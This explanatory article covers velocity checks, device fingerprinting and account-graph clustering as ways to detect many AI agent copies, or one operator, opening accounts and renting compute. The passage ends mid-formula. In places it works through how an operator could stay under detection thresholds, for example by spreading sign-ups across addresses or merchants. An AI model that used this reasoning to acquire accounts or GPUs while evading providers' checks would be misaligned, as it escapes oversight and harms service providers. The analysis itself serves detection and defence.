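# Velocity checks and the detection of many AI agents acting alike

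## What are velocity checks, and what would many AI copies run into?

A velocity check is a rule that flags or blocks activity when too many events tied to one key, such as a card, an address or a device, occur within a set time. Payment firms, cloud providers and websites use these rules against abuse that no single event reveals. Suppose a cloud provider receives 1,000 sign-ups in an hour. Each has a plausible name, a working email address and a card that the bank accepts, and a clerk reviewing any one alone would approve it. If all 1,000 came from one internet address, that address would average about 167 sign-ups every ten minutes. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells websites a rule that reacts to more than 20 in that time. If the sign-ups came from 1,000 different internet addresses, each address would have only one sign-up, and the rule would not react.

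According to *Velocity Check*, a glossary entry by the payment firm PXP, most honest cardholders make a few payments a day and keep to the same billing addresses, devices and email accounts. A burst of payments on one key is therefore suspicious even when each payment looks normal.

The 1,000 applicants might be 1,000 people who saw the same advertisement, one person with a script, or, now that AI agents can fill in web forms, one person running many copies of the same agent. Mixtures are also common. In *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* (2026), Lee reports that a customer of Cloudflare, a firm that filters traffic for websites, complained that more than half of its 1,000 new users in a month were fake identities that took the free trial and disappeared. Lee adds that checking whether activity is automated no longer settles such cases, because honest customers also use AI agents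 and some fraudsters work by hand.

### The terms

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out, such as clicking a button on a web page. Agent copies are running instances of an AI agent that share the same model, software and instructions. A fleet is all the accounts or agent copies that one person, organisation or AI system, called the operator, controls at once.

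Defenders can use a device fingerprint, which is a set of attributes read from a browser, device or connection that together identify it or narrow it to a small group. The fingerprint that AWS computes from a visitor's browser stays the same when the visitor discards one session and starts another, so it is useful against repeat applicants. However, AWS notes that the fingerprint is not unique to one client. Two strangers with the same laptop model and browser version could share one.

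Account linking means inferring that separate accounts have one operator because they share attributes or behave alike. *EvilCohort* (Stringhini, Mourlanne and colleagues, 2015) describes a detection system that relies on criminals having a limited number of infected computers to work through. They reach many accounts from the same machines, so the accounts cluster around shared internet addresses.

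A false positive is an honest customer flagged as abusive, and a crude rule produces many of them. Stringhini and colleagues examined one day of email from about 21 million accounts at a large webmail service. If the service had treated every account with two or more internet addresses as malicious, 77% of the accounts it caught would have sent no spam, because many people read their mail on both a phone and a desktop computer. With a threshold of ten addresses, the share would still have been 32%.

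### From an email address to a rented computer

An operator who wants to rent computing power from AWS must first open an account, which requires an email address and password, contact details, a payment method with a billing address, a phone number to which AWS sends a code, and sometimes a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. Activation usually takes minutes and at most 24 hours. Some companies also check identity documents, and cloud providers limit how much a new account may rent. At each step the company can examine one applicant alone or compare applicants with one another, a difference that matters little for a single customer but a great deal for a fleet of AI copies.

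An email address costs next to nothing, and throwaway services provide as many as anyone wants. Cloudflare's email checks, as Lee describes them, assess each address separately. They detect whether it comes from a throwaway service and grade its risk, rating a first and last name at a familiar domain as less risky than a random string at a new one. *Account abuse protection*, Cloudflare's documentation for the same product, also covers bulk account creation and describes how websites can choose to log, challenge or block suspicious sign-ups.

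A payment card lets a service check an individual applicant against a bank's records. AWS places a small hold on the card and requires the billing address to match the one the bank has on file. Services can also compare cards across applicants. PayPal's *Risk Threshold Rules* let a merchant count how many different card numbers are used with the same billing postal code within a set number of minutes, and that count can be too high even if every card is valid.

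The phone code likewise shows only that this applicant can receive messages at this number. To compare applicants, the company counts how many gave the same number. A website may also watch the browser during sign-up. Some of the sign-up rules that AWS sells to other sites test a single request. They check whether the password appears in a database of stolen ones, whether the browser shows signs of automation, and whether the mouse movements and key presses look human. Other rules in the same package count requests by internet address, browser session, phone number and postal address.

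The next check is know-your-customer (KYC), which verifies a customer's real identity, usually with documents and a face match. AWS does not list a KYC check in its standard sequence; it uses "identity verification" to mean the phone code and the CAPTCHA, with additional steps for some accounts in India. Companies that sell access to AI models ask for more in certain cases. According to OpenAI's help page *API Organization Verification*, the applicant needs an original government ID and, on request, a selfie. Matching the face to the document involves only one applicant, but OpenAI also lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and enforcing that limit requires comparing each applicant with all earlier ones. The limit used to be looser. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that one ID could verify one organisation every 90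 days.

An account that gets this far still cannot rent much. AWS sets quotas when a customer opens an account, and a request that would exceed them fails. *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists the defaults for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud for European customers. In each region, an account can use five standard virtual processors and none in the machine families that have graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run. The quotas rise with use or on request. Google Cloud's limits may also grow as a customer uses more, and its new accounts face a cap on GPUs across all regions together, according to *Allocation quotas*.

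A quota limits each account separately and doesn't compare accounts with each other, which gives an operator a reason to want many of them. At the AWS defaults, a hundred new accounts would together get 500 standard processors but no GPUs, because the default GPU quota is zero. To get GPUs, each account would need either a request that AWS grants or a history of use. Building that history takes time, during which someone may notice that the accounts belong together.

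### The Sybil attack

Telling many customers from one customer with many names was hard before AI agents existed. In a Sybil attack, one party gains influence or resources by posing as many separate users. The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a short paper about peer-to-peer systems, in which ordinary computers store or process data for one another. Such systems often keep the same file on several machines so that losing one does no harm, but this protection fails if the machines are really one machine under several names.

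Douceur separates the entity, a real participant, from the identity, the name under which it appears over time. His model favors the defender because every message between honest participants arrives and nobody can flood the network. Without an authority to consult, a participant can directly confirm that two identities belong to different entities only by setting a task that one entity could not do alone, such as solving two computing puzzles by the same deadline. Douceur proves four results from this model, each in a few lines.

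- If a dishonest entity has ρ times the resources of the weakest participant that the system admits, it can present ρ identities. A puzzle easy enough for an old phone lets a server with a hundred times the power pass as a hundred phones.
- If the tester does not challenge all newcomers at the same moment, one dishonest entity can present any number of identities, because it frees its resources after each test and uses them again.
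- Suppose the tester also accepts anyone for whom *q* accepted identities vouch. Then *q* dishonest entities can bring in an unlimited number of false ones. A smaller group of *f* entities can do the same if it has the combined resources of *q* + *f* minimal participants.
- If the honest participants do not coordinate when they test newcomers, even a dishonest entity with minimal resources can obtain |C|/*q* identities (rounded down), where |C| is the number of honest participants. With 10,000 honest participants and *q* = 10, that makes 1,000.

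To rule out the attack, all participants would need nearly equal resources, and everyone would have to test all newcomers at the same time. Each newcomer would also need more participants to vouch for it than there are dishonest or broken participants in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for any large system. The four results are proofs and this is a judgement, but it is a safe one for the open internet, where one visitor may have an old phone and another a data centre.

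The proofs no longer apply once a trusted authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different entity. Companies that sell computing power rely on phone companies, banks and states that issue passports for this. Phone companies and banks don't guarantee that each identity belongs to a different person, since one person may hold several numbers and several cards. A passport comes closer, and OpenAI's limit of one verification per person is an attempt to tie each account to a different person. *The Sybil Attack* gives no method for doing this. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out this gap and adds that in practice the work is manual or in person, that it can be slow and costly, and that the authority must also find and revoke stolen identities.

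Douceur also warned that a system's designers can rely on an authority without realizing it. A network that identifies its members by internet address relies on whoever assigns the addresses, and a technical change made for unrelated reasons can remove the protection. A velocity check keyed to internet addresses has the same weakness.

### Does volume help or hurt?

One can argue either way about whether an operator with many near-identical agent copies gets past these hurdles more easily than an operator with one.

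Running many copies may help an operator because starting another copy costs little, and companies have to leave room for failure because honest people fail all the time. Another AI developer, Anthropic, says on its help page *Identity verification on Claude* that users get several attempts, since most failures have causes like a badly lit photograph. If each copy had a 1% chance of passing a check and the attempts were independent, a hundred copies would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. (Tests of AI models often count success this way. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025), which measures skills that an AI system would need to copy itself, reports how often at least one of ten tries succeeds.) One success may be all the operator wants, and discovering it afterwards may not undo it. Lee observes that by the time an account is visibly abusive, the website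 has already paid to acquire the customer and the free credits are gone.

The argument that volume hurts the operator is that each additional copy raises some count and leaves more of the same evidence to compare. Copies with the same model, software and instructions may present the same device fingerprint, fill in the form in the same way or fall back on the same card. Once the company confirms that one copy is abusive, it can search for the same pattern and find others that had already passed every test. A lone applicant leaves no other copies to match. The operator also can't easily vary everything. Lee calls changing internet addresses effortless, but a steady supply of new and credible accounts is hard to produce. The search is useful only if the pattern is rare among honest customers. If it is common, most matches are false positives, as in the webmail data, and the company cannot act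 on them.

Each case depends on a different kind of similarity between the copies. Outcome correlation is the tendency of copies to succeed or fail together at the same check. When it is high, a hundred copies attempting the same face match amount to little more than one attempt, and the chance that at least one passes falls from 63% towards 1%.

Trace correlation is the tendency of copies to leave matching evidence, so that finding one exposes others. When it is high, an operator can lose a thousand accounts because one was discovered.

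Similarity in fingerprints and similarity in puzzle results need not go together. Language models vary their output from run to run, so copies with identical fingerprints could still differ in whether they solve a puzzle, and copies on quite different devices could all fail because the model cannot do the task. How much either kind of similarity matters also depends on what the operator wants. Someone who needs a single verified account can lose the other 999 and still succeed. Someone who wants GPUs from a hundred new accounts has to keep all of them open, and keep the provider from linking them, until the quotas rise.

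## How does a velocity check work, and what does it miss?

Whether a company notices that many agent copies have one operator depends first on what its rules count. A velocity check has five parts: a key that the events share, the event counted, a window of time, a threshold, and a response when the count reaches the threshold. *Create risk rules and lists*, a guide by the payment firm Checkout.com, gives this example: `velocity(card_number, 30d, declined) > 1`. The key is the card number, the event is a declined payment, the window is 30 days, and the threshold is more than one, so the rule applies from the second decline. The merchant chooses the response separately.

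Changing any part of the rule changes who it flags. If it counted declines per device instead of per card, it would flag one person who tried two stolen cards and had each declined once, which a per-card count misses. If it counted all payments instead of declines, it would flag anyone who shops twice in a month.

Visa's *Anti-Enumeration and Account Testing Best Practices for Merchants* (2023) recommends several responses. A merchant can present a CAPTCHA (for instance, after five payment requests from one internet address or card within a set time), insert random pauses, lock an account after a number of wrong entries, or put an address on a list for manual review. The choice matters because some of the people affected will be honest. A CAPTCHA delays them by a few seconds, but blocking them loses the merchant a sale. A pause slows a guessing program without requiring the merchant to decide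 who is honest.

### Ways of counting

The simplest method is the fixed window, in which the system keeps one counter per key and resets it to zero when the window ends. PayPal's version lets merchants choose a window of up to 178 minutes. This method uses very little memory, but it can miss a burst of activity that spans a reset. Suppose a website flags any internet address with six or more sign-ups in a calendar day. If one address makes five sign-ups at 23:58 and five more at 00:02, it has made ten in four minutes, but neither day's count reaches six.

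A sliding window closes this gap by counting back from now, so the sixth sign-up within 24 hours triggers the rule even if some came before midnight and some after. The exact version stores the time of every event and discards those older than 24 hours, which takes a lot of memory for keys with many events. A common shortcut stores only yesterday's total and today's, and treats yesterday's events as evenly spread. At 06:00, the last 24 hours include three quarters of yesterday, so an address with four sign-ups yesterday and three today gets an estimate of 3 + 0.75 × 4 = 6, and the rule flags it. If yesterday's four all came before 06:00, the true count is three and the flag is a mistake.

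A token bucket limits the rate of events for each key. The bucket holds at most *B* tokens and refills at *r* tokens a day. Each event uses one token, and if the bucket is empty, the event has to wait or fails. Over *t* days, a key can therefore produce at most *B* + *rt* events. With *B* = 5 and *r* = 5, an address can make five sign-ups at once, then one every 4.8 hours. This suits websites that want to allow a brief burst of honest activity but not a sustained one. The system doesn't need a history of events, because it stores only the number of tokens left and the time of the last update.

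A count of distinct items measures how many different values appear under a key, such as cards per device. If a customer mistypes one card's security code four times and someone else tries four stolen cards, a plain count gives four in both cases, but a count of distinct cards gives one for the first and four for the second. The system must store the cards it has already counted, although a rule with a threshold of six never needs to store more than six per device in each fixed window. For keys with millions of values, algorithms such as HyperLogLog estimate the distinct count to within a few percent using a few kilobytes of memory. Visa also suggests looking for the reverse pattern, a single payment account with logins from many internet addresses.

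### Choosing a threshold

Limiting how many accounts one internet address can create is among Visa's recommendations to merchants. Choosing the limit is harder, as an example with assumed numbers shows. The website again flags addresses with six or more sign-ups in a day. Suppose that honest sign-ups from an ordinary home address follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a steady average rate. If the average is *m* a day, the probability of exactly *k* sign-ups is

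P(*k*) = e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

For *m* = 0.5, the probability of exactly six is about 0.0000132 and the probability of seven or more is about 0.000001, so the rule wrongly flags about 14 in a million addresses each day.

An address shared by an office, or by many phones on a mobile network, has more honest sign-ups. If it averages five a day, the probability of six or more in a day is 38%. On a website with a million ordinary addresses and a thousand shared ones, the rule produces about 14 false positives a day from the ordinary addresses and 384 from the shared ones. The shared addresses are 0.1% of the total but account for about 96% of the false positives. Real sign-ups cluster more than they would under a Poisson distribution, because a teacher may ask a whole class to register on the same morning, so the estimate of 14 in a million is too low.

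An operator who wants a thousand accounts can stay below the threshold by making five sign-ups a day from each address, which takes 200 addresses for one day or ten addresses for 20 days. The rule therefore makes mass sign-ups require more addresses or more time, but doesn't prevent them. The website can increase those requirements only by accepting more false positives.

| Sign-ups that trigger the rule | False positives among ordinary addresses (average 0.5) | False positives among shared addresses (average 5) | Addresses needed for 1,000 sign-ups in a day |
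|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 88% | 500 |
| 6 | 14 in a million | 38% | 200 |
| 10 | under 1 in a billion | 3% | 112 |
| 18 | under 1 in a billion | 5 in a million | 59 |

Lowering the threshold from six to three means the operator needs 2.5 times as many addresses, but it multiplies the false positives among ordinary addresses by about a thousand. Raising it to 18 avoids flagging the offices, but the operator then needs only 59 addresses. The website could use six for homes and 18 for shared addresses if it can tell them apart.

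The website can also add keys. PayPal, for example, allows only one field per rule but any number of rules. If the website also applies the limit of five to cards and phone numbers, a fleet of a thousand accounts needs 200 of each. Most of the cost then comes from whichever is hardest to obtain. That is unlikely to be the internet address, which Lee of Cloudflare described as effortless to change.

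### Moltbook

When a website doesn't limit sign-ups, one person can easily create many accounts. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that attracted wide attention in late January 2026, claimed to have 1.5 million agents. The security firm Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database contained about 1.5 million agent login keys but listed only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner.

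Wiz states that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop because there was no rate limiting, but later in the same post it describes the guardrails more mildly, as limited. It was also reported at the time that one researcher's agent registered about 500,000 accounts, though this figure does not appear in Wiz's post. If that figure is right, those accounts made up a third of the claimed membership, and the average for everyone else falls to about 59 agents per owner.

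The database is good evidence that the membership figure was a poor measure of how many people took part. It is weaker evidence for the broader claim by Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, that Moltbook was largely humans operating fleets of bots (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Moltbook could not check whether an account belonged to an AI agent or to a person with a script. The ratio of accounts to owners doesn't distinguish them either, because someone running 88 real AI agents would produce the same ratio as someone running 88 scripts. Even the number of humans is approximate, because the owner records contained email addresses and handles on the social network X, and one person can have several.

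According to Wiz, Moltbook's repairs on 31 January and 1 February closed the database to outsiders, but none of the repairs it lists limited registration. A cap of five agents per owner would have kept the 17,000 owners to 85,000 agents, unless some owners had registered more than once.

### Card testing

In card testing, criminals try many card numbers in small transactions to find those that work. Visa describes two versions. In an enumeration attack, the criminal guesses missing details, such as the expiry date or the security code, by submitting one combination after another. In account testing, the criminal already has the details and makes one or two small payments, often below $10, to see whether the card is active. The criminal can then use the working cards for fraud or sell them.

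Visa's *Protect Against Account Testing and Fraudulent Authorizations* (2016) pointed out that velocity checks deal better with guessing than with account testing. A criminal guessing a security code makes every attempt on the same card, so a count per card rises quickly. A three-digit code has 1,000 possible values, so a bank that blocks a card after five wrong codes leaves the criminal a 0.5% chance of guessing the code. Account testing puts only one or two payments on each card, as an honest customer does, so a count per card never reaches its threshold.

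To detect account testing, a merchant has to choose a key that the tests have in common. Visa recommends counting by internet address, device and email address. It also recommends watching for many approvals or declines among cards with the same first digits, which identify the issuing bank, because testers typically concentrate on cards that share them. But a broader key also counts more honest customers. Visa (2017) suggested that banks look for merchants with an unusual concentration of payments, but warned that banks would need a more sophisticated analysis to avoid rejecting good transactions.

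Failed attempts are a useful sign too. PCI SSC, the council that sets security standards for the card industry, gives the example of a criminal who makes 10,000 attempts an hour with a success rate of 2%. In a day, that yields 4,800 valid cards and 235,200 declines. Some testers also cancel, or reverse, a payment as soon as the bank approves it. In 2016, Visa described a case in which testers had reversed 40% of the payments, and its later guidance tells merchants to watch for a rise in reversals.

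Under a limit on attempts, a card tester needs far more addresses for each success than someone opening accounts, because far fewer of the tester's attempts succeed. If every internet address can make five attempts a day, the criminal in PCI SSC's example needs 48,000 addresses to keep up the pace, and each address produces one valid card every ten days on average. Under the same limit, an operator whose sign-ups nearly all succeed gets about five accounts per address per day. Fleets of agent copies could be in either position. If a copy has only a 1% chance of passing a check, each success takes 100 attempts on average, or 20 addresses for a day. Even if copies are cheap to run, the operator still needs enough addresses, cards and phone numbers to make those attempts.

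A merchant can count only the payments that reach it, so a criminal who spreads tests over many shops may stay below the limit at each one. Visa describes other criminals who avoid a shop's rules altogether by opening merchant accounts under invented business identities, or by taking over a real merchant's account and submitting payments through it. A card network has records from all these merchants, and Visa uses machine learning to search its records for testing in near real time.

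### Visa's monthly thresholds

Visa also holds acquirers, the banks or firms that process merchants' card payments, responsible for how much testing they let through. A fact sheet on its Acquirer Monitoring Program gives the current rules (Visa, 2025). A merchant exceeds the enumeration limit if, in one month, Visa identifies at least 300,000 of the merchant's payment requests as enumeration and these make up at least 20% of all the merchant's requests. Both approved and declined requests count. PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* (2026), which lists card-network changes for October 2026 and beyond, includes no new enumeration threshold.

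This is a velocity check keyed on the merchant, with a one-month window. The criminal in PCI SSC's example would generate 300,000 requests in 30 hours, but at a merchant with two million requests a month, those tests would be only 15% of the total, and the merchant would stay within the limit. A small shop with 20,000 requests a month would also stay within it, even if nearly all of them were tests. The threshold identifies merchants that testers use heavily, and the acquirer then has to act. A fleet that divides its attempts among many merchants may not push any of them over the threshold.

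The same program has a second threshold, which covers completed fraud. Each month, Visa divides the total number of a merchant's fraud reports and customer disputes by its number of settled transactions, counting only payments made without the physical card. In the Asia-Pacific region, Canada, the EU and the United States, the limit was 2.2% when the program's new rules took effect in June 2025, and it fell to 1.5% on 1 April 2026. It applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 such reports and disputes a month. *What are the thresholds for disputes and fraud*, a help page by Checkout.com, gives the same rate and date. This measure is a late signal of card testing, because cardholders have nothing to dispute when a test is declined and may not notice a small approved charge for weeks.

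### Limits in EU law

Payments in the EU normally require strong customer authentication, in which the payer provides at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), or a physical trait (such as a fingerprint). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets payment firms skip this step for small amounts, but limits how often they can do so. The figures for these amounts and limits are unchanged in the consolidated text of September 2023.

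An online payment can skip strong authentication if it is no more than €30 and the payer's earlier online payments since the last strong authentication either total no more than €100 or number no more than five in a row. For contactless payments in shops, the limits are €50 per payment and either €150 in total or five payments in a row. The regulation also requires a temporary or permanent block after at most five consecutive failed authentications.

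The count of small payments has no time window. It resets only when the payer authenticates, whereas a daily limit would reset the next day. A thief who has a card number but not the owner's phone soon runs out of payments on that card. An operator who pays with their own card can authenticate whenever the bank asks, so the limit hardly affects them.

These figures will apply for some time yet. According to Mondaq's *The New EU Payments Rulebook (PSD3/PSR)*, negotiators agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, and it will apply 21 months after it enters into force. The EU had not yet adopted the text in April 2026, so the regulation cannot apply before 2028. Zammit and Savona say that the agreed text keeps the exemption for small payments but asks the European Banking Authority to update the technical standards, so the amounts could still change.

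A regulator that sets a threshold also has to decide what counts as one payer. A bank asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) whether the limits for small payments apply to an account or separately to each person who may use it. It also asked whether card payments and bank transfers share one count, and whether all of one person's cards do. If every card has its own count, someone with three cards has three allowances of €100. If there is one count per person, the bank has to know that the three cards have the same owner. A bank can look that up for cards it issued, but a merchant that receives three cards from three different banks has to infer this from other details the payments share.

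## How do shared devices, addresses and cards link separate accounts?

Accounts or payments can share details such as an internet address, a device or an email account, and some of these are much stronger evidence of a common owner than others. Two accounts that pay with the same card probably belong to one household, but two that both use Chrome on Windows may be unrelated. So to link accounts, a company has to estimate how often strangers would share each detail by chance.

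### How a website builds a fingerprint

A website can collect the parts of a device fingerprint at three layers. At the network layer, the server can read the visitor's internet address and the format of the data packets, which differs slightly between operating systems. At the connection layer, the browser lists the encryption methods it supports and then sends headers with each request. One header, the User-Agent, describes the browser and operating system, and another lists the user's preferred languages. At the browser layer, a script in the page reads the screen size, the time zone, the number of processor cores and the model of the graphics chip. The site usually condenses these browser values into one short code to compare visitors quickly.

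*How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (Berke, Bacis and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes passive fingerprinting, which uses only what the browser sends anyway, from active fingerprinting, which runs code on the visitor's device. A browser can't detect passive fingerprinting.

Different tools record different layers of a visit, so a site has to work out which records belong together. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) matched browser fingerprints to server logs by internet address, User-Agent and cookie within a two-minute window. Comparing sources can also expose false values. Eckersley's *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* reports a 2010 experiment in which 378 browsers claimed to be iPhones but had the Flash player installed, which iPhones did not support.

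### Measuring a fingerprint in bits

If a share *P* of all browsers has a particular fingerprint, its surprisal is

*I* = −log₂ *P*

bits. Each bit halves the number of browsers that could have produced the fingerprint. At 18 bits, one browser in 2¹⁸, or 262,144, matches. A site with 10 million visitors would then expect about 38 others to match any one visitor, so a match is evidence that two accounts share a device but not proof.

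The entropy of a fingerprinting method is the average surprisal over all browsers. A method that averages 18 bits can be covering both a rare desktop computer with a unique fingerprint and a popular phone that thousands of people own.

Eckersley, of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, collected fingerprints from 470,161 browsers and estimated that the fingerprints had at least 18.1 bits of entropy. Of these fingerprints, 83.6% were unique. Many visitors had heard of the test through technology websites, and Eckersley called the sample quite biased. Browser makers have also changed what browsers reveal since then. The list of installed plugins had the highest entropy in 2010, but Chrome now returns the same list for everyone.

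Berke and colleagues recruited paid survey participants in the United States in December 2023. They combined 13 attributes from 8,400 people and found that 60.2% had a unique browser fingerprint. The fingerprints had an entropy of 12.1 bits. The most informative attribute was the graphics chip (6.8 bits), followed by screen resolution (5.5) and the User-Agent (4.6). In 2010, EFF had put the User-Agent at about 10.5 bits, enough to narrow a visitor to one in 1,500. Part of the drop is because browsers now deliberately put less detail in that header, but the two samples also differ.

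The 13 separate entropies add up to 33.5 bits, far more than the 12.1 bits of the combined fingerprint. One reason is that the attributes overlap. An Apple graphics chip already implies an Apple device, so learning the operating system as well adds little. Eckersley notes more generally that surprisals add up only when the attributes are independent. The other reason is the sample size. Among 8,400 people, even a perfect fingerprint can't have more than log₂ 8,400, or about 13 bits, of entropy.

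Small samples also make fingerprints look more unique than they would be on a large site. *What Browsers Do in the Shaders* (2026), which measures a newer way for web pages to use the graphics chip, found that 1,091 of 1,095 participants had a unique full fingerprint. A fingerprint that one person in 8,400 has would often be unique in a sample of that size, but about 1,200 of 10 million visitors would share it. *Hiding in the Crowd* (Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry, 2018) studied about two million fingerprints from visitors to a French news site and found that only 33.6% were unique. An earlier volunteer study using the same 17 attributes had found that 90% of fingerprints from desktop computers were unique.

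Fingerprints also change, so the absence of a match is weak evidence that two accounts have different owners. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, cites research in which 80% of browser fingerprints changed within ten days. A company can partly compensate by looking for near matches. In Eckersley's data, 37.4% of returning visitors changed fingerprint at least once, perhaps because the site showed them their results and so encouraged them to experiment. A simple program guessed which old fingerprint each new one had come from, and 99.1% of its guesses were right. More detail doesn't always help, because the most distinctive values may be the least stable, as *What Browsers Do in the Shaders* found for measurements of how long the graphics chip takes to do a task.

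### The account graph

A company can combine its accounts and their attributes in a graph, a network of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Each account is a node, and so is each card, device fingerprint, phone number and internet address. An edge joins each account to each attribute it has used, so two accounts that have used the same card are two edges apart.

Next, the company gives each shared attribute a weight according to its rarity. A simple weight is log₂(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts on the site and *n* is the number that have the attribute. This is the surprisal again. For a site with 10 million accounts and some assumed counts, the weights are:

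| Shared attribute | Accounts that have it | Weight in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 2 | 22.3 |
| Device fingerprint | 40 | 17.9 |
| Mobile network address | 20,000 | 9.0 |
| Chrome on Windows | 3,000,000 | 1.7 |

Suppose the company links two accounts if their shared attributes total at least 22 bits. At that threshold, an account would match about two others by chance. Accounts A and B share a card, so the company links them. It also links B and C, which share a device fingerprint and a mobile address, because those attributes total 26.9 bits if they are independent. It does not link C and D, which share only the mobile address.

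The company then has to divide the linked accounts into clusters. The simplest method is to treat each connected component, a set of accounts joined by chains of links, as a cluster. If A is linked to B and B to C, all three belong to one component, even though A and C share nothing directly. This is useful when an operator changes one attribute at a time, but a single wrong link can merge two large, unrelated groups.

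Community detection reduces this risk by looking for groups with many links inside and few to the outside. A common measure of a good division is modularity:

*Q* = Σ [*L*/*m* − (*d*/2*m*)²]

The sum runs over all clusters. *L* is the total weight of the links inside a cluster, *m* is the total weight of all links in the graph, and *d* is the sum of the members' link weights, so a link inside the cluster counts twice. The squared term is roughly the share of links that would fall inside the cluster if accounts were linked at random. Suppose two groups of 50 accounts have every pair within each group linked, and one link of equal weight connects the groups. Treating them as one cluster gives *Q* = 0, and treating them as two gives about 0.5. Community detection therefore separates the groups, while connected components would merge all 100 accounts.

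Finally, the company scores each cluster by how likely it is to be abusive. This step is needed because the links show only that the accounts probably belong together, which is also true of a family's accounts. The score might depend on the number of accounts, the share that the company has already confirmed as abusive, and whether names or email addresses follow a pattern.

Rarity weights work less well against large fleets. If an operator opens 1,000 accounts with a fingerprint that no other account has, the fingerprint is no longer rare on that site, and its weight falls from over 22 bits to about 13. A company can avoid this by counting only established honest customers when it calculates rarity. How much this matters for agent copies depends on how similar their fingerprints are. *FP-Agent* (2026) found that the fingerprints of AI agents running on local computers mostly reflect those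 computers.

### Linking accounts through the machines that use them

Stringhini and colleagues designed EvilCohort around criminals' limited supply of infected computers. It builds such a graph from IP addresses alone. Each day it connects every account to the addresses that used it and discards accounts with fewer addresses than a set threshold. It then links each pair of accounts, weighting the link by the number of addresses they share. Unlike a rarity weight, this treats a busy office address and a private home address alike. Finally, it groups the accounts by the Louvain method. This method starts with every account in its own cluster and moves accounts one at a time to whichever neighboring cluster raises modularity most, then repeats with whole clusters as the nodes.

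In the one-day test, about 1.7% of the accounts that EvilCohort flagged with a threshold of ten addresses were false positives. Flagging every account with ten or more addresses, without looking for clusters, had produced 32% false positives. Stringhini and colleagues then ran EvilCohort on five months of data from the webmail service, with 1.2 billion sent emails and an average of 25 million active accounts a day. It flagged 1,217,830 accounts in 17,803 clusters, and they estimated a false positive rate of 1.9%.

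That estimate uses a lenient test. The researchers counted a whole cluster as malicious if at least 10% of its accounts were known spammers, so there could be no direct evidence against up to 90% of the accounts in a cluster counted as malicious. Of the flagged accounts, 59% had sent at least one email that the webmail service marked as spam on the day EvilCohort flagged them. The researchers regard the other 41%, about 502,000 accounts, as spammers that the service had missed. They also examined 100 random clusters by hand and found signs of automation in every one. Most of the flagged accounts were therefore probably malicious, but some of the 502,000 may have been honest accounts in a bad cluster, and the 1.9% would not include them.

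In the one-day test, EvilCohort also missed more than 90% of the roughly 170,000 heavy senders of spam that the service had identified, using the threshold of ten. About 66,500 of them had used a single internet address all day, so it could not detect them. With a threshold of two, it found about 95,000, but the share of false positives rose to 9.1%. An operator who gives every account its own address would also escape. Stringhini and colleagues argue that this makes a criminal's operation less efficient, because whenever the service closes an account, the machine tied to it becomes useless. That loss of efficiency matters to someone with a fixed number of infected computers, but less to someone who can cheaply get a new address for the same machine.

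### LinkedIn's clusters of sign-ups

EvilCohort needs accounts that several machines have already used. LinkedIn instead looked for fake accounts at registration, when there is less to compare. *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (At Scale Conference, 2016) describes LinkedIn's approach as first grouping accounts that share one or more characteristics, then classifying each group as benign or malicious.

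*Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks* describes how LinkedIn grouped all sign-ups from one internet address on one day into a cluster. A machine-learning model then evaluated the cluster as a whole, using what its members had typed, such as names, email addresses, employers and universities. Some features measured patterns within the cluster, such as whether all the email addresses had the same arrangement of letters and digits. Others compared the cluster with the whole membership, such as whether all the names were rare. Thirty sign-ups from one address in a day are suspicious if all the names are equally rare, even though a single rare name is unremarkable.

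Unlike a velocity check, the model can tell 30 students registering at school from 30 fake accounts, because the students will probably have ordinary names and varied email addresses.

LinkedIn reported an AUC of 0.98 on accounts held back from training and 0.95 on data from outside the original sample. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model gives a random malicious cluster a higher score than a random legitimate one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. LinkedIn also reported that, after deployment, the model had found more than 250,000 fake accounts.

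Most flagged clusters can be legitimate even when a model has a high AUC. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 clusters are malicious, and that LinkedIn chose a cutoff that catches 75% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, which is plausible for an AUC of 0.95. The model would flag 75 malicious clusters and 495 legitimate ones, so only 13% of its flags would be correct. A stricter cutoff would raise that share but miss more malicious clusters.

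Grouping by address and date can also miss an operator who spreads sign-ups over many addresses or days. Each cluster may then have only one or two members, too few to show a pattern. Because the design has two stages, the grouping stage can use another feature, such as employer or email pattern, without much change to the scoring stage.

### SybilEdge and friend requests

Facebook disabled over 2.2 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, most of them within minutes of creation. Fake accounts that passed these early checks still made up roughly 5% of monthly active users that year, according to *Friend or Faux* (Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg, 2020). The paper's algorithm, SybilEdge, looks for these accounts by examining their friend requests.

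Many earlier systems assumed that connected accounts tend to be either all real or all fake, and spread trust outward from users known to be real. That works only once an account has made most of its connections, so tests often excluded accounts younger than one to six months. SybilEdge detects fake accounts sooner because it uses data Facebook already has on the people who receive their friend requests. Fake accounts target some recipients more than others, and some recipients accept requests from real people much more often than from fakes.

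The algorithm starts with the odds that a new account is fake and updates them with every request:

new odds = old odds × (*r*ₛ/*r*ᵦ) × (*a*ₛ/*a*ᵦ)

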